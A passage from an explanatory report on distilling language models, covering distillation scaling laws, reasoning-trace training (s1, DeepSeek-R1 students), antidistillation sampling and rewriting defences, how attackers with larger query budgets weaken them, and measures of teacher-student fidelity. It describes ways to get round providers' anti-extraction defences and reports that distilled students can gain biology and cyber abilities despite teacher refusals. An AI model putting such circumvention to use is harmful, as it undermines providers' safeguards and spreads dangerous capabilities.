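The claim that imitation doesn't improve problem solving was too broad. When Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter trained Qwen3-4B on correct solutions, its mathematics score rose by 34 points, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation works with narrow data. Gemma-2-2B, a weaker base model, finished with a much lower score, which is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' second conclusion.

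Even so, a poor result from training on stored answers doesn't show that the base model has reached its limit. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and tested it on four sets of mathematics competition problems. The student's average score was 15.6% before training and 17.3% after training on the teacher's stored answers. When the teacher instead gave its probabilities for the student's own attempts, the score rose to 32.8%. The base model and teacher were the same, so most of the difference came from the training method. Gudibande and colleagues compared adding more data with using a better base model, but did not test such methods.

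### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The strongest available teacher often doesn't produce the best student, a finding known as the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using the largest controlled set of distillation experiments they knew of. They trained students from scratch on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, with teachers and students ranging from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students had access to the teacher's full probabilities at every position.

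The measure of quality was the loss on new text, for which lower is better. For a model trained in the ordinary way, with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the loss follows

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $E$ is the part that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments. A larger model or more data shrinks the second term.

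For a student with $N_S$ parameters, trained on $D_S$ tokens by a teacher whose own loss is $L_T$, the law becomes

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The last bracket shrinks when the student is larger or trains for longer. The factors before it describe how hard the teacher is to imitate, and they grow as the teacher's loss falls. The ratio $L_T/\tilde{L}_S$ compares the teacher with what the student could achieve by itself, and the formula's behaviour changes around $L_T/\tilde{L}_S = d_1$. The law predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

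An improvement in the teacher therefore has two opposing effects. It lowers the first term of the law, $L_T$, and raises the second. With invented numbers, a student might do as follows:

| Teacher's loss | Second term | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 0.10 | 2.90 |
| 2.50 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| 2.30 | 0.45 | 2.75 |

The first improvement in the teacher helps the student, and the second makes the student worse. The second term is always positive, so the law as written never predicts that a student will beat its teacher, although a few students in the experiments did.

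Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. They conclude that the gap between teacher and student is a difference in learning ability, and that a difference in size is only one possible cause. In all their experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. Past a certain point, the student could no longer match the teacher closely enough to benefit from the improvement.

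Something similar happens when developers fine-tune a finished model on text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of the same training answers, one reworded by GPT-4.1 and the other by the student, Qwen3.5-4B. The student kept more of its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, when it trained on its own wording. A stronger teacher than GPT-4.1 did not remove the loss, which suggests that the problem was how much the teacher's text differed from the student's, as it was for Ishmam and Marino's web agents. But GPT-4.1's versions better instilled the character traits that the training was meant to teach, so a developer who keeps to the student's own style may preserve its abilities but get a weaker copy of the teacher's behaviour.

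### When distillation saves computing

Whether distillation is cheaper than ordinary training depends on which costs the developer has to pay. A model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ arithmetic operations to process a token and three times as many to learn from it. If the teacher trained on $D_T$ tokens, the total cost is roughly

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

The three terms are the compute for training the student, computing the teacher's probabilities and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count, because this one is inaccurate for small models. For a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, computing the teacher's probabilities takes 2.3 times as much compute as training the student, and training the teacher takes 49 times as much.

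According to the law, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the student's budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data or computing, ordinary training always catches up, even if the teacher's training isn't counted. If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives the better model at every budget. If distillation gave the better model in that case, training a second model and copying it would minimise the loss more effectively than minimising it directly.

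A company that copies a rival's model meets the second condition, because the rival has already paid for the teacher. But the company can't use the law to predict its results. The law's constants come from students that started with random weights and were trained on the teacher's probabilities, while the company would normally start with a pretrained student and train it on text alone.

### New ability or ability already there?

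Gudibande and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining. A stronger version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people.

The best evidence for this view comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how much information one has to add to a pretrained model before it does a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define this amount as

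$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

where $P$ is a computer program and its length is in bits. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works shows that the minimum is no larger.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2%. That is far too little information to teach arithmetic to a model that couldn't already do it. A version of Olmo3-7B that had not been pretrained never scored above 1.1% with any program tested, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%.

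The same experiments also show limits. No program raised the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, above 58.4% on GSM8K. The rest of the model's training brought its score to 82.8%, though that training included practice problems for the test, which may account for part of the increase.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that changing only a model's final layer was enough to reproduce the effects of its safety training but left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can have an ability that is not reachable from its last layer, and that retraining this layer is an inefficient way to bring the ability out.

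Giving models many attempts at each problem tests more directly whether distillation adds ability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If distillation only made solutions the base model could already produce more probable, the base model should catch up with the student when both have many attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with its base model. DeepSeek had trained the student on answers from DeepSeek-R1, including the long reasoning. The student stayed well ahead no matter how many attempts both models had. Models trained by reinforcement learning did not keep such a lead.

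To find out what made the difference, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model: the base model, a student DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 answers from R1, and a student of their own. They trained theirs only on problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, using up to four correct solutions to each from another teacher, QwQ-32B. They expected these solutions to teach the student how to reason without adding mathematical knowledge.

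Their student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with many attempts the base model matched and even surpassed it. Of 18 hard problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, their student never solved seven, and DeepSeek's student never solved two. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek's student solved 70.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 attempts.

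Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. The experiment is suggestive, but the AIME has just 30 problems, and the two models solved 21 and 17 of them. DeepSeek's student also had at least 26 times as many examples, came from a different teacher and may have trained on harder problems. Any of these differences could have helped it solve more problems without teaching it new mathematical facts.

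## What written-out reasoning adds, and what happens when it is hidden or altered

A reasoning trace gives a student the steps that led to the teacher's answer as well as the answer itself. Students trained on traces have made large gains in mathematics, in one case after only a thousand examples, about half of them correct. In tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, students trained on summaries of the reasoning did worse than those trained on the full text, which both companies now hide. Researchers have also found ways to alter traces so that students learn less from them, but some of these methods are much less effective once the student's developer adapts to them.

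### Many small steps instead of one jump

Suppose the arithmetic tutor answers "47 × 36" with only "1,692". A student that gives this answer a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on it, and training makes "1,692" more likely after "47 × 36". The loss doesn't show which part of the calculation the student can't do, and the example helps little with 48 × 36, which is 1,728.

Now suppose the tutor shows its working:

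1. 47 × 6 = 282
2. 47 × 30 = 1,410
3. 282 + 1,410 = 1,692

If the student gives the three results probabilities of 90%, 90% and 50%, its losses on them are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.69. Most of the loss falls on the addition, which is the step the student needs to practise. If it wrote out its working this way, it would already get the whole sum right about 40% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.4). Writing out the steps also gives the student more computation, because a network does a fixed amount for each token, and lets it read back results such as 282 when it needs them. A student that answers at once has to fit the entire calculation into a few tokens.

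The small steps also recur from one problem to the next. There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and 300 bare answers would cover fewer than 4% of them. But each multiplication breaks down into four products of single digits, such as 7 × 6, and there are only 100 of those. If the traces included these products, 300 traces would show each one about a dozen times on average.

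Traces can even make a hopeless problem easy. In noisy parity, for example, a model's final digit depends on a secret list of positions. Suppose the model also wrote "odd" or "even" after each digit to track its count of 1s in those positions. Whenever a 1 changed the word, its position would have to be on the list. Each position holds a 1 about half the time, so twenty examples would almost certainly reveal the whole list.

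### From 800,000 traces to 1,000

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. An early version, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to start from. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), R1-Zero's outputs showed it checking and reconsidering its work, but were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added examples and further training to correct these problems. It then used R1 as the teacher for smaller Qwen and Llama models, and trained the Qwen students on about 800,000 samples by ordinary fine-tuning.

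The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model directly by reinforcement learning. After more than 10,000 steps, it only roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model that scored 50.0%. Training on the teacher's traces therefore improved the base model much more than its own trial and error did. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that a model already produces occasionally, and the much larger R1 had more good reasoning to strengthen. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. It also reflects the reinforcement learning methods of early 2025, although the Qwen team's later results with on-policy distillation support the same conclusion.

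Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, asked how few traces would do. They started with 59,029 questions, more than half of them from a collection of mathematics problems, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and a solution for each. They then cut the set down in three stages:

1. They removed examples with technical errors or faulty formatting, which left 51,581.
2. They removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496.
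3. They drew 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer traces.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 graphics cards. The table compares the resulting model with other 32-billion-parameter models. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
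|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 (Gemini's traces) | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 (QwQ's traces) | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke-32B (R1's traces) | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's student (R1's traces) | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so s1's gain there amounts to seven more correct answers. Its gain on MATH500, about 43 more correct answers out of 500, is firmer evidence. Gemini scored 60.0% on the AIME. The models in the table differ in their teachers and in how their developers selected the examples, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples. But on all three tests, training on a thousand traces closed more than half of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek's student.

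The choice of examples mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked a thousand at random, or took only the longest traces or only the most varied questions, the student did about 30% worse on the AIME on average. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen thousand. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar case for small datasets.

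A thousand traces can't contain much mathematics that a large pretrained model hasn't seen. They more likely taught s1 to reason at length and check its work, using knowledge it already had. Another experiment supports this. When s1 produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software removed the marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, s1 had counted two *r*s in "raspberry", and after the added "Wait" it counted again and found three. This method raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without changing its weights. The benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and too many could get s1 stuck in a loop.

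More attempts alone don't explain the gain. Muennighoff and colleagues also had the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer. It still scored below s1, although voting can miss correct answers that the model gives less often.

### Wrong steps can still teach

Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept wrong solutions in their data because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the thousand traces correct. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by altering long traces before training a student on them. Using traces with wrong answers or removing words typical of reasoning made little difference. The structure of the trace mattered, meaning how each step builds on, revisits or departs from earlier ones. They conclude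 that the content of individual steps has minimal impact.

A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still teach the student, because most of its steps may be correct. Suppose the tutor is multiplying 47 by 36 and writes 47 × 6 = 272, then correctly works out 47 × 30 = 1,410 and adds the two products to get 1,682. The final answer is wrong, but the student still learns to split the problem into tens and ones and add the parts, and other traces in the data will correct the faulty product. The student would learn the error too if every trace repeated it.

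Jiang's experiments on defences against distillation fit this explanation. In one, the teacher replaced 30% of its responses with plausible ones that led to a wrong answer. The student's scores on MATH500 and a programming test stayed within about 3% of those with clean data, but its conversation rating fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of ten. The student had enough sound examples of mathematics and code to outweigh the corrupted ones, while open-ended replies evidently gave it less to correct itself with.

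### Small students and long traces

Long traces don't suit every student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared small models trained on long traces with the same models trained on short ones, and also compared larger teachers with smaller ones. It defines the learnability gap as the student's score with the long traces or larger teacher minus its score with the short traces or smaller teacher. For small students, the gap was often negative. This is a version of the capacity gap described earlier, in which a better teacher produces a worse student.

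Prior training matters as well as size. Models specialised in mathematics had less trouble than general models of similar size, and instruction-trained models had less than base models. The paper suggests that small models may lack the knowledge needed to follow a strong reasoner. Breaking a problem into steps only helps when the student can nearly manage each step. If a trace uses a theorem the student has never learned, the student will struggle with the step that applies it, however clearly the teacher writes it out.

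In the multiplication example, a student that gave each of the three results a probability of 10% would have a loss of 6.9 on the trace and would get the sum right only once in a thousand attempts. A developer might get better results by training that student on shorter problems first. The student also has more chances to make a mistake when it writes long traces itself.

A small model can still benefit from long traces. In tests by Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved AIME problems that its base model could not. It learned from about 800,000 samples, so the difficulty small models have with long traces may be partly due to too little training data.

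### Gains in subjects the data barely cover

In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic stated that distilled students can improve at biology and cybersecurity tasks even when their training data contain little about those subjects. If this is right, a teacher that refuses to answer dangerous questions would not fully prevent its students from gaining dangerous abilities, because they would learn some of them from ordinary mathematics and programming traces.

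The claim is plausible for the reasoning that such tasks require. A student may know the relevant biology from pretraining but make mistakes when combining five facts in order. Practice at checking intermediate results in algebra could reduce those mistakes. The claim is much less plausible for the facts themselves, since learning one fact doesn't reveal another.

The s1 results give it some indirect support. The student's score on GPQA Diamond rose by 7.6 points, or about 15 questions, after training on a set drawn largely from mathematics. But that set also included some biology, chemistry and physics, and GPQA questions differ greatly from the practical work that worries Anthropic. A direct test would be to train one student on a set of traces and another on the same set with the biology removed, then compare the two on biology tasks.

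According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), the Chinese company Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. If so, this shows that cyber skills can pass to a student, but not that they do so when the data contain little on the subject.

### What a summary leaves out

Companies that hide their models' reasoning usually offer a summary instead. For 47 × 36, it might read, "Multiplied by the ones and the tens separately, then added." The student would learn the plan but get no practice at the three calculations. If the tutor had first written 272 and then corrected it to 282, the summary might also leave out the correction, and the student would miss an example of how to recover from an error.

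Anthropic tested how much a student model loses when it is trained on summaries of Anthropic's own model's reasoning instead of the full text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports the results. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, solving about 43 fewer problems. The difference shows what the exact wording added, but working out how much the summaries taught would also require the student's score before training.

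OpenAI ran a similar comparison in work on coding and defensive security, and reported it in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, students trained on exact traces again did better than students trained on high-level summaries. OpenAI measured this after giving the students a small amount of reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed the gap.

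Both companies want to justify hiding their models' reasoning, and both chose the tests, but their results agree with independent work. Of the 27 combinations of defence and test that Jiang tried, only one substantially reduced what the student learned. It removed the working from mathematics answers, which more than halved the student's score. Missing information may not account for the whole fall, because a student trained on bare answers learns to give bare answers and may stop writing the working that it could have produced before.

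Removing explanations from programming answers did no harm in Jiang's experiments, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. The difference probably lies in the tasks, because written reasoning helps a student model more when less of it can be inferred from the answer. Jiang's test asked only for short functions, whereas in SWE-bench a model has to find the cause of a fault in a large program, and the few lines it changes don't show which files it read, which explanations it ruled out or why.

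### Altering the traces so that they teach less

A provider may prefer to return a readable trace that is bad for training. Rewording alone doesn't achieve this, so the alteration has to target what the student learns. Jiang had a second model paraphrase the teacher's responses as freely as it could while keeping them correct, and the student scored 69.4% on MATH500, compared with 67.8% when trained on the original text.

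Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the teacher is writing. Their method favours tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student will use the text, so it keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights, $q_\theta(x)$ the probability it gives to token $x$, and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a set of test problems. Training on $x$ with a small step of size $\eta$ changes that loss by about

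$$\ell\big(\theta + \eta\nabla \log q_\theta(x)\big) - \ell(\theta) \;\approx\; \eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log q_\theta(x)$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which a quantity rises fastest. Calculating the right-hand side separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the product of two gradients is the same whichever comes first, so it also measures how fast the probability of $x$ rises as the proxy's weights move in the direction that makes the proxy worse. The provider can therefore proceed as follows:

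1. Calculate $g = \nabla\ell(\theta)$ once, and save two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly along $g$ and one moved slightly the other way.
2. Before each new token, run both copies. The tokens that the worse copy favours are the harmful ones:

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log q_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x) - \log q_{\theta-\epsilon g}(x)}{2\epsilon}$$

3. Draw the token from the teacher's probabilities $p(x)$ after adjusting them for harm:

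$$p'(x) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\log p(x)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the tutor has written "7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and", and gives "carry" a probability of 80%, "keep" 15% and "drop" 5%. If the adjustments $\lambda\hat\Delta$ are −0.5, 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 63%, 19% and 18%. The tutor will now tell more students to drop the 4, and more children too.

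Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model, from a different family, as the student. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, the teacher scored 72% and an ordinary student reached up to 52%. When the researchers accepted a 4% drop in the teacher's accuracy, the student's score fell to as low as 40%. Raising the temperature enough to cause the same drop in the teacher left the student at about 52%. In another test, the defended traces left the student worse than it had been before distillation, while the teacher still scored 70%. Raising the temperature alone did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

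Ma and colleagues object that antidistillation sampling, when strong enough to work, often produces unnatural or incoherent text. They let the teacher write normally and then have a second model rewrite the trace, keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. The simplest version instructs that model to make the trace less useful for training. A stronger version searches for a better instruction. A model proposes several, the researchers train proxy students on traces rewritten under each one, and the model uses the resulting scores to propose new instructions. The defence reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left the teacher's accuracy unchanged or higher. It harmed stronger students more, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning better.

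These results limit Li and colleagues' finding that content hardly matters. Random errors in a minority of steps do little harm, but a systematic change to the reasoning in the traces can do a lot, depending on the change. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier method that removed a model's remarks to itself and put each intermediate conclusion before its reasoning. This method preserved the meaning well but did little to stop distillation.

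### Why the strength of a defence depends on the attacker

The tests of these defences mostly assume a student's developer who asks each question once, keeps whatever comes back and trains on it. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about a defence has no clear meaning until it specifies three things about the attacker:

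- the query budget, $Q$, which is the total number of requests the attacker can make
- the data budget, $D$, which is the number of different prompts available
- the interface profile, $P$, which covers what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the output and what comes back

Separating $Q$ from $D$ matters because good prompts and extra requests have different costs. A developer with 5,000 good mathematics problems may afford 20,000 requests, and can use the other 15,000 to retry problems that the teacher got wrong the first time. Work that the developer does on its own computers, such as filtering the responses, counts towards neither $Q$ nor $D$, since the provider can't limit it.

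Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 school arithmetic problems. Under the original assumptions, the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by about 20%. Simple processing of the collected text recovered much of the student's loss. At the defence's weaker settings, a larger query budget brought the student within a few per cent of the accuracy it would have reached without the defence. A small change in the interface extended this result to all the settings at which the teacher remained reasonably accurate.

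Libon and colleagues also propose a way to choose the attacker's query budget. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest users to ask again. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, an honest user needs about 1.4 requests on average to get a correct answer, and there is no reason to assume that an attacker makes fewer. A stronger defence therefore justifies a larger budget. When they set the budget this way, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger defence settings.

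Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Distillation Game*, which treats the problem as a game. The teacher produces text meant to be useful to customers but bad for training, and the student responds by giving more weight to the examples that teach it most. Defences looked considerably weaker against this student than against a passive one. Allouah and colleagues also derive a defence that combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student as the teacher generates text.

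Neither study shows that every defence fails. Libon and colleagues tried a few attackers against a single method, and did not test Ma and colleagues' rewriting or the summaries that companies use. There is reason to expect summaries to hold up better, because they leave out the detail of the teacher's reasoning. An altered trace still contains most of that reasoning, so a developer may be able to undo or avoid the alteration. Libon and colleagues argue that a weak defence can be worse than none if a provider believes it is strong, because companies and regulators may rely on it and stop looking for a better one.

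### What hiding the reasoning has achieved, and who pays for it

Outsiders have sometimes recovered hidden reasoning. OpenAI's internal testers recovered it in 54.0% of their attempts against GPT-6 Astra, but in only 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a drop in actual use, with distillers extracting a number of reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Anthropic's own post gives the same drop as 90% to 99%, based on "early evidence", though Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

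A reduction of this size needn't reduce what students learn by the same proportion. A hundredth of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be 8,000, eight times as many as s1 used. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that five times as many prompts would raise its student's AIME score by about ten points. At that rate, a tenfold cut would lower the score by about 14 points. That loss would be serious for a company trying to match the leading models, but less so for a developer that wants one narrow skill and can choose its examples well. Harder tasks with longer traces may need far more data than school mathematics competitions do.

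The defences also affect honest customers. Anthropic's "preserved thinking" requires some developers to change software that already works with Claude. A separate classifier blocks suspected extraction attempts, and Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a company that sends a million could have up to a thousand blocked by mistake. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has reportedly charged for blocked requests again, as long as the safeguard that blocked them meets the 0.1% standard.

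O'Shei thinks the greater harm is that customers can no longer read reasoning they have paid for. People who run AI agents use the reasoning to trace what went wrong, and it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. O'Shei concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, but without it a faulty process can run longer before anyone notices. A summary restores some of this oversight, though the person supervising an agent may need the same details that a student model would have learned from.

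Anthropic loses revenue too, because distillers are paying customers. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt at distillation, and reports giving up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. It has urged other providers to adopt similar defences, since a distiller that can't get Claude's reasoning can turn to a model with weaker protection.

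## How closely a student matches its teacher answer by answer

A student can match its teacher's score and still give different answers, as the example of the arithmetic tutor showed. Distillation makes a student's answers more like its teacher's, but researchers have usually found that the two still disagree substantially, even when they are the same size. Most papers on distillation report only scores. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that this leads readers to assume the student has kept abilities the score doesn't measure, such as knowing when not to answer.

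### Measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is top-answer agreement, the share of prompts on which the two models' most probable answers are the same. It ignores all the other probabilities, so the student that always answers 62 to "17 × 6" would count as a match. It also tends to be high for any two accurate models. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models that score 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of the questions, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. As a control, Stanton and colleagues train another student the same way from a different teacher and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. Only agreement above that level is evidence of copying.

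Agreement on errors is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. It leaves out right answers because good models share those anyway. If models picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match a third of the time. Real models match more often because some wrong answers are tempting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found a typical rate of about 60%. The rate was only two points higher for models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence of copying unless they are compared with those of unrelated models, and tests of a model's origin, such as the one in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), compare several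 candidate teachers.

KL divergence on held-out prompts, which the student didn't train on, compares all the probabilities the two models assign. Outsiders can't compute it for a closed teacher because it requires both models' probabilities. The average can also be low even when the models match very poorly on a few prompts. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared distilled students with students trained without a teacher, using networks that classify sprays of particles from physics experiments. Distillation lowered the divergence for all 30 pairs of teacher and student, by more than half on average.

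A related measure uses the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. *ResOPD* (2026) reports that the teacher's average loss on the student's tokens fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 during training, and takes this as a sign of higher fidelity. But a student can also get a lower loss by being too predictable. In the earlier example of a teacher that answers A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, a perfect copy would have an average loss of 0.80, while a student that always answers A would have 0.36.

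Finally, a judge can try to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. This needs only the text of the responses and can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure. But if one judge fails, a more capable one might still succeed.

### Students that disagreed with teachers of the same size

Stanton and colleagues trained students on their teachers' full probabilities. Each teacher was either one network or several whose predictions were averaged, and each student had the same design as the individual networks in its teacher. The table shows their results on new film reviews, which the networks classed as positive or negative, and on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection.

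| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| Photographs | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| Photographs | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |

The first student scored one point higher than its teacher but disagreed with it on more than one review in eight. Because each review had only two possible answers, the student and teacher would have agreed on 68% of reviews even if their mistakes had been independent. In further tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

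Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause of the disagreement. It couldn't be a lack of capacity, because a student with the same design as a single-network teacher would match it perfectly if it had the same weights. Too little training data explained only part of the disagreement. On handwritten digits, a simple task, enough images raised agreement above 99%. On CIFAR-100, they altered the training images and added artificial ones, but agreement with a five-network teacher never rose above about 86%.

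The main cause of the mismatch was optimisation, the process of adjusting the weights to lower the loss. In a simplified test, after 300 passes through its training images, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of them, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. The researchers then started students part of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way or less settled on a poor solution, while a student that started 37.5% of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the same random weights as the teacher had no effect on agreement, which was 77% either way.

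Stanton and colleagues used small networks trained from scratch, so their results may exaggerate the problem for language models. A student fine-tuned from the teacher's base model starts with weights close to the teacher's. On the other hand, the students in their experiments learned from the teacher's full probabilities, while a student of a closed language model learns only from text.

Later work on language models also found that better students don't necessarily match their teacher more closely. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained Qwen and Llama students with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. On simple arithmetic, agreement between small Qwen students and a 14-billion-parameter teacher reached 94.5%. But students that agreed more with their teacher did not perform significantly better on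 any of six arithmetic tests, and they performed significantly worse on two. "Performance" here seems to mean the gain from distillation, since the paper reports that performance falls as students get larger. Distillation also made the students' written working more like the teacher's, but this similarity barely correlated with performance.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found the opposite relationship when teacher and student had the same design and the training set was small. The students that matched their teachers most closely gained the most, though agreement never reached 100%.

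### A test of whether a judge can tell them apart

Hasan borrows a definition from cryptography, in which a judge plays a game:

1. A hidden coin toss decides whether the teacher or the student will answer.
2. The judge sends up to $q$ prompts and reads the responses.
3. The judge guesses which model answered.

The judge's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr(\text{correct guess}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A judge's advantage in telling the student from the teacher ranges from 0 to 0.5. The student is indistinguishable from the teacher, up to a limit $\epsilon$, if no judge in a stated class $\mathbb{A}$ can achieve an advantage greater than $\epsilon$ with $q$ prompts and a computing budget $t$. Hasan calls this "bounded" indistinguishability because it applies only to a stated set of prompts.

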